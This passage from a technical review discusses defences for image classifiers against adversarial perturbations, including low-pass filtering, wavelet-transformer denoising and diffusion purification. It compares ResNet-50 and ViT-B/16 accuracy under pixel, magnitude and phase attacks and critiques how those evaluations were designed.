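A low-pass filter removes detail from the image but leaves a low-frequency attack intact. For example, a filter that keeps only the mean turns the row of pixels (10, 12, 10, 12) into (11, 11, 11, 11). If an attacker first brightens every pixel by 2, the filter returns (13, 13, 13, 13), so the whole change reaches the classifier.

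An attacker doesn't need to know the cutoff, because computing the gradient through the filter gives a direction that the filter lets through. For the same reason, low-frequency perturbations got past the competition-winning denoiser that Sharma and colleagues tested.

A low-pass filter might help a CNN if low-frequency perturbations must be larger to fool it. It is less promising for a plain ViT, which would lose some accuracy from the missing detail and remain exposed to low-frequency perturbations, against which it is relatively weak. For transformers, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on the low and middle frequencies of attacks.

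### Denoisers and diffusion models

A learned denoiser can try to repair the image instead of deleting a frequency band. *Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets to split the attacked image into a coarse picture and three sets of fine detail. A transformer extracts features from the image and from the detail. Cross-attention then combines them, using one set of features to determine the weights for averaging the other. The network repeats this on the coarse picture at two smaller scales and then reconstructs a clean image. Pramanick and colleagues then retrain the classifier on denoised attacked images.

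Most of the perturbation lay in the fine detail, but classifiers need some of that detail, so the method does not discard it. Since the denoiser also works on coarser scales, it could in principle learn to remove lower-frequency perturbations if its training attacks contain them. The tests included FGSM attacks with perturbation limits of 0.2 on MNIST, 0.1 on a similar set of clothing images and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Only the denoiser uses a transformer. The classifiers it protects are ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, so the results don't show how well it would protect a ViT.

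*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* does test ViTs, and it includes phase attacks. Its defence adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The noisy image is

$$x(t)=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x(0)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

where $x(0)$ is the attacked image, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls as the diffusion time $t$ increases. The main experiments stop at $t=0.15$ on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the noise covers small perturbations but leaves the picture recognisable.

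The attacks were those of Kim and colleagues, with a distortion weight of $\lambda=5\times10^4$. The table compares ordinary models, the same kinds of model with diffusion purification, and adversarially trained models chosen for their robustness to AutoAttack at 4/255. It gives percentage accuracy on subsets of 512 ImageNet images.

| Model | Defence | Clean | Pixel attack | Magnitude attack | Phase attack |
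|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.7 | 1.2 | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| ResNet-50 | purification | 70.1 | 64.3 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial training | 63.9 | 29.5 | 48.1 | 49.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 80.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | purification | 76.0 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | adversarial training | 67.8 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 66.0 |

The adversarially trained ViT-B lost less than two points under the phase attack, although it had been trained on pixel perturbations. Protection against pixel changes can evidently carry over to phase changes, which makes sense because every phase attack also changes the pixels.

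How far it carries over is uncertain, because equal $\lambda$ does not mean equal distortion. If a robust model's loss rises only slowly, the attacker's best solution may be to leave the image almost unchanged. A small drop in accuracy could therefore mean either that the ViT withstood a strong phase attack or that the attack barely changed the image. Plotting accuracy against PSNR, as Kim and colleagues did for ordinary models, would distinguish the two.

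Purification gives even higher accuracy, but the comparison favours it because the attacker's loss includes only the classifier, and the purifier cleans the image after the attack is finished. The attack on the adversarially trained model is computed directly against that model. The purified accuracies therefore measure robustness against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or ignores it.

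There is also a reason to expect an informed attacker to use low frequencies. If an image component and the noise have average squared strengths $S$ and $N$ at some frequency, the best linear denoiser multiplies that frequency by

$$\frac{S}{S+N}.$$

Where the image is ten times as strong as the noise, $S=100N$ and the factor is 0.99. Where it is a tenth as strong, the factor is 0.01. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so this denoiser would pass a low-frequency perturbation almost unchanged and suppress a high-frequency one. A diffusion model, unlike this denoiser, is nonlinear and may be able to distinguish a low-frequency perturbation from the content of a photograph.

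The ViT-B result is consistent with this more favourable possibility, since the attacks on that model put most of their distortion at low and middle frequencies and purification still restored almost all the accuracy. But the added noise might also push an image back across a decision boundary the attack had only just crossed. An attacker who computed gradients through both the diffusion model and the classifier could search for phase changes that survive the noise and its removal. The 75.0% under the phase attack is only an upper estimate of ViT-B's accuracy against that attacker.
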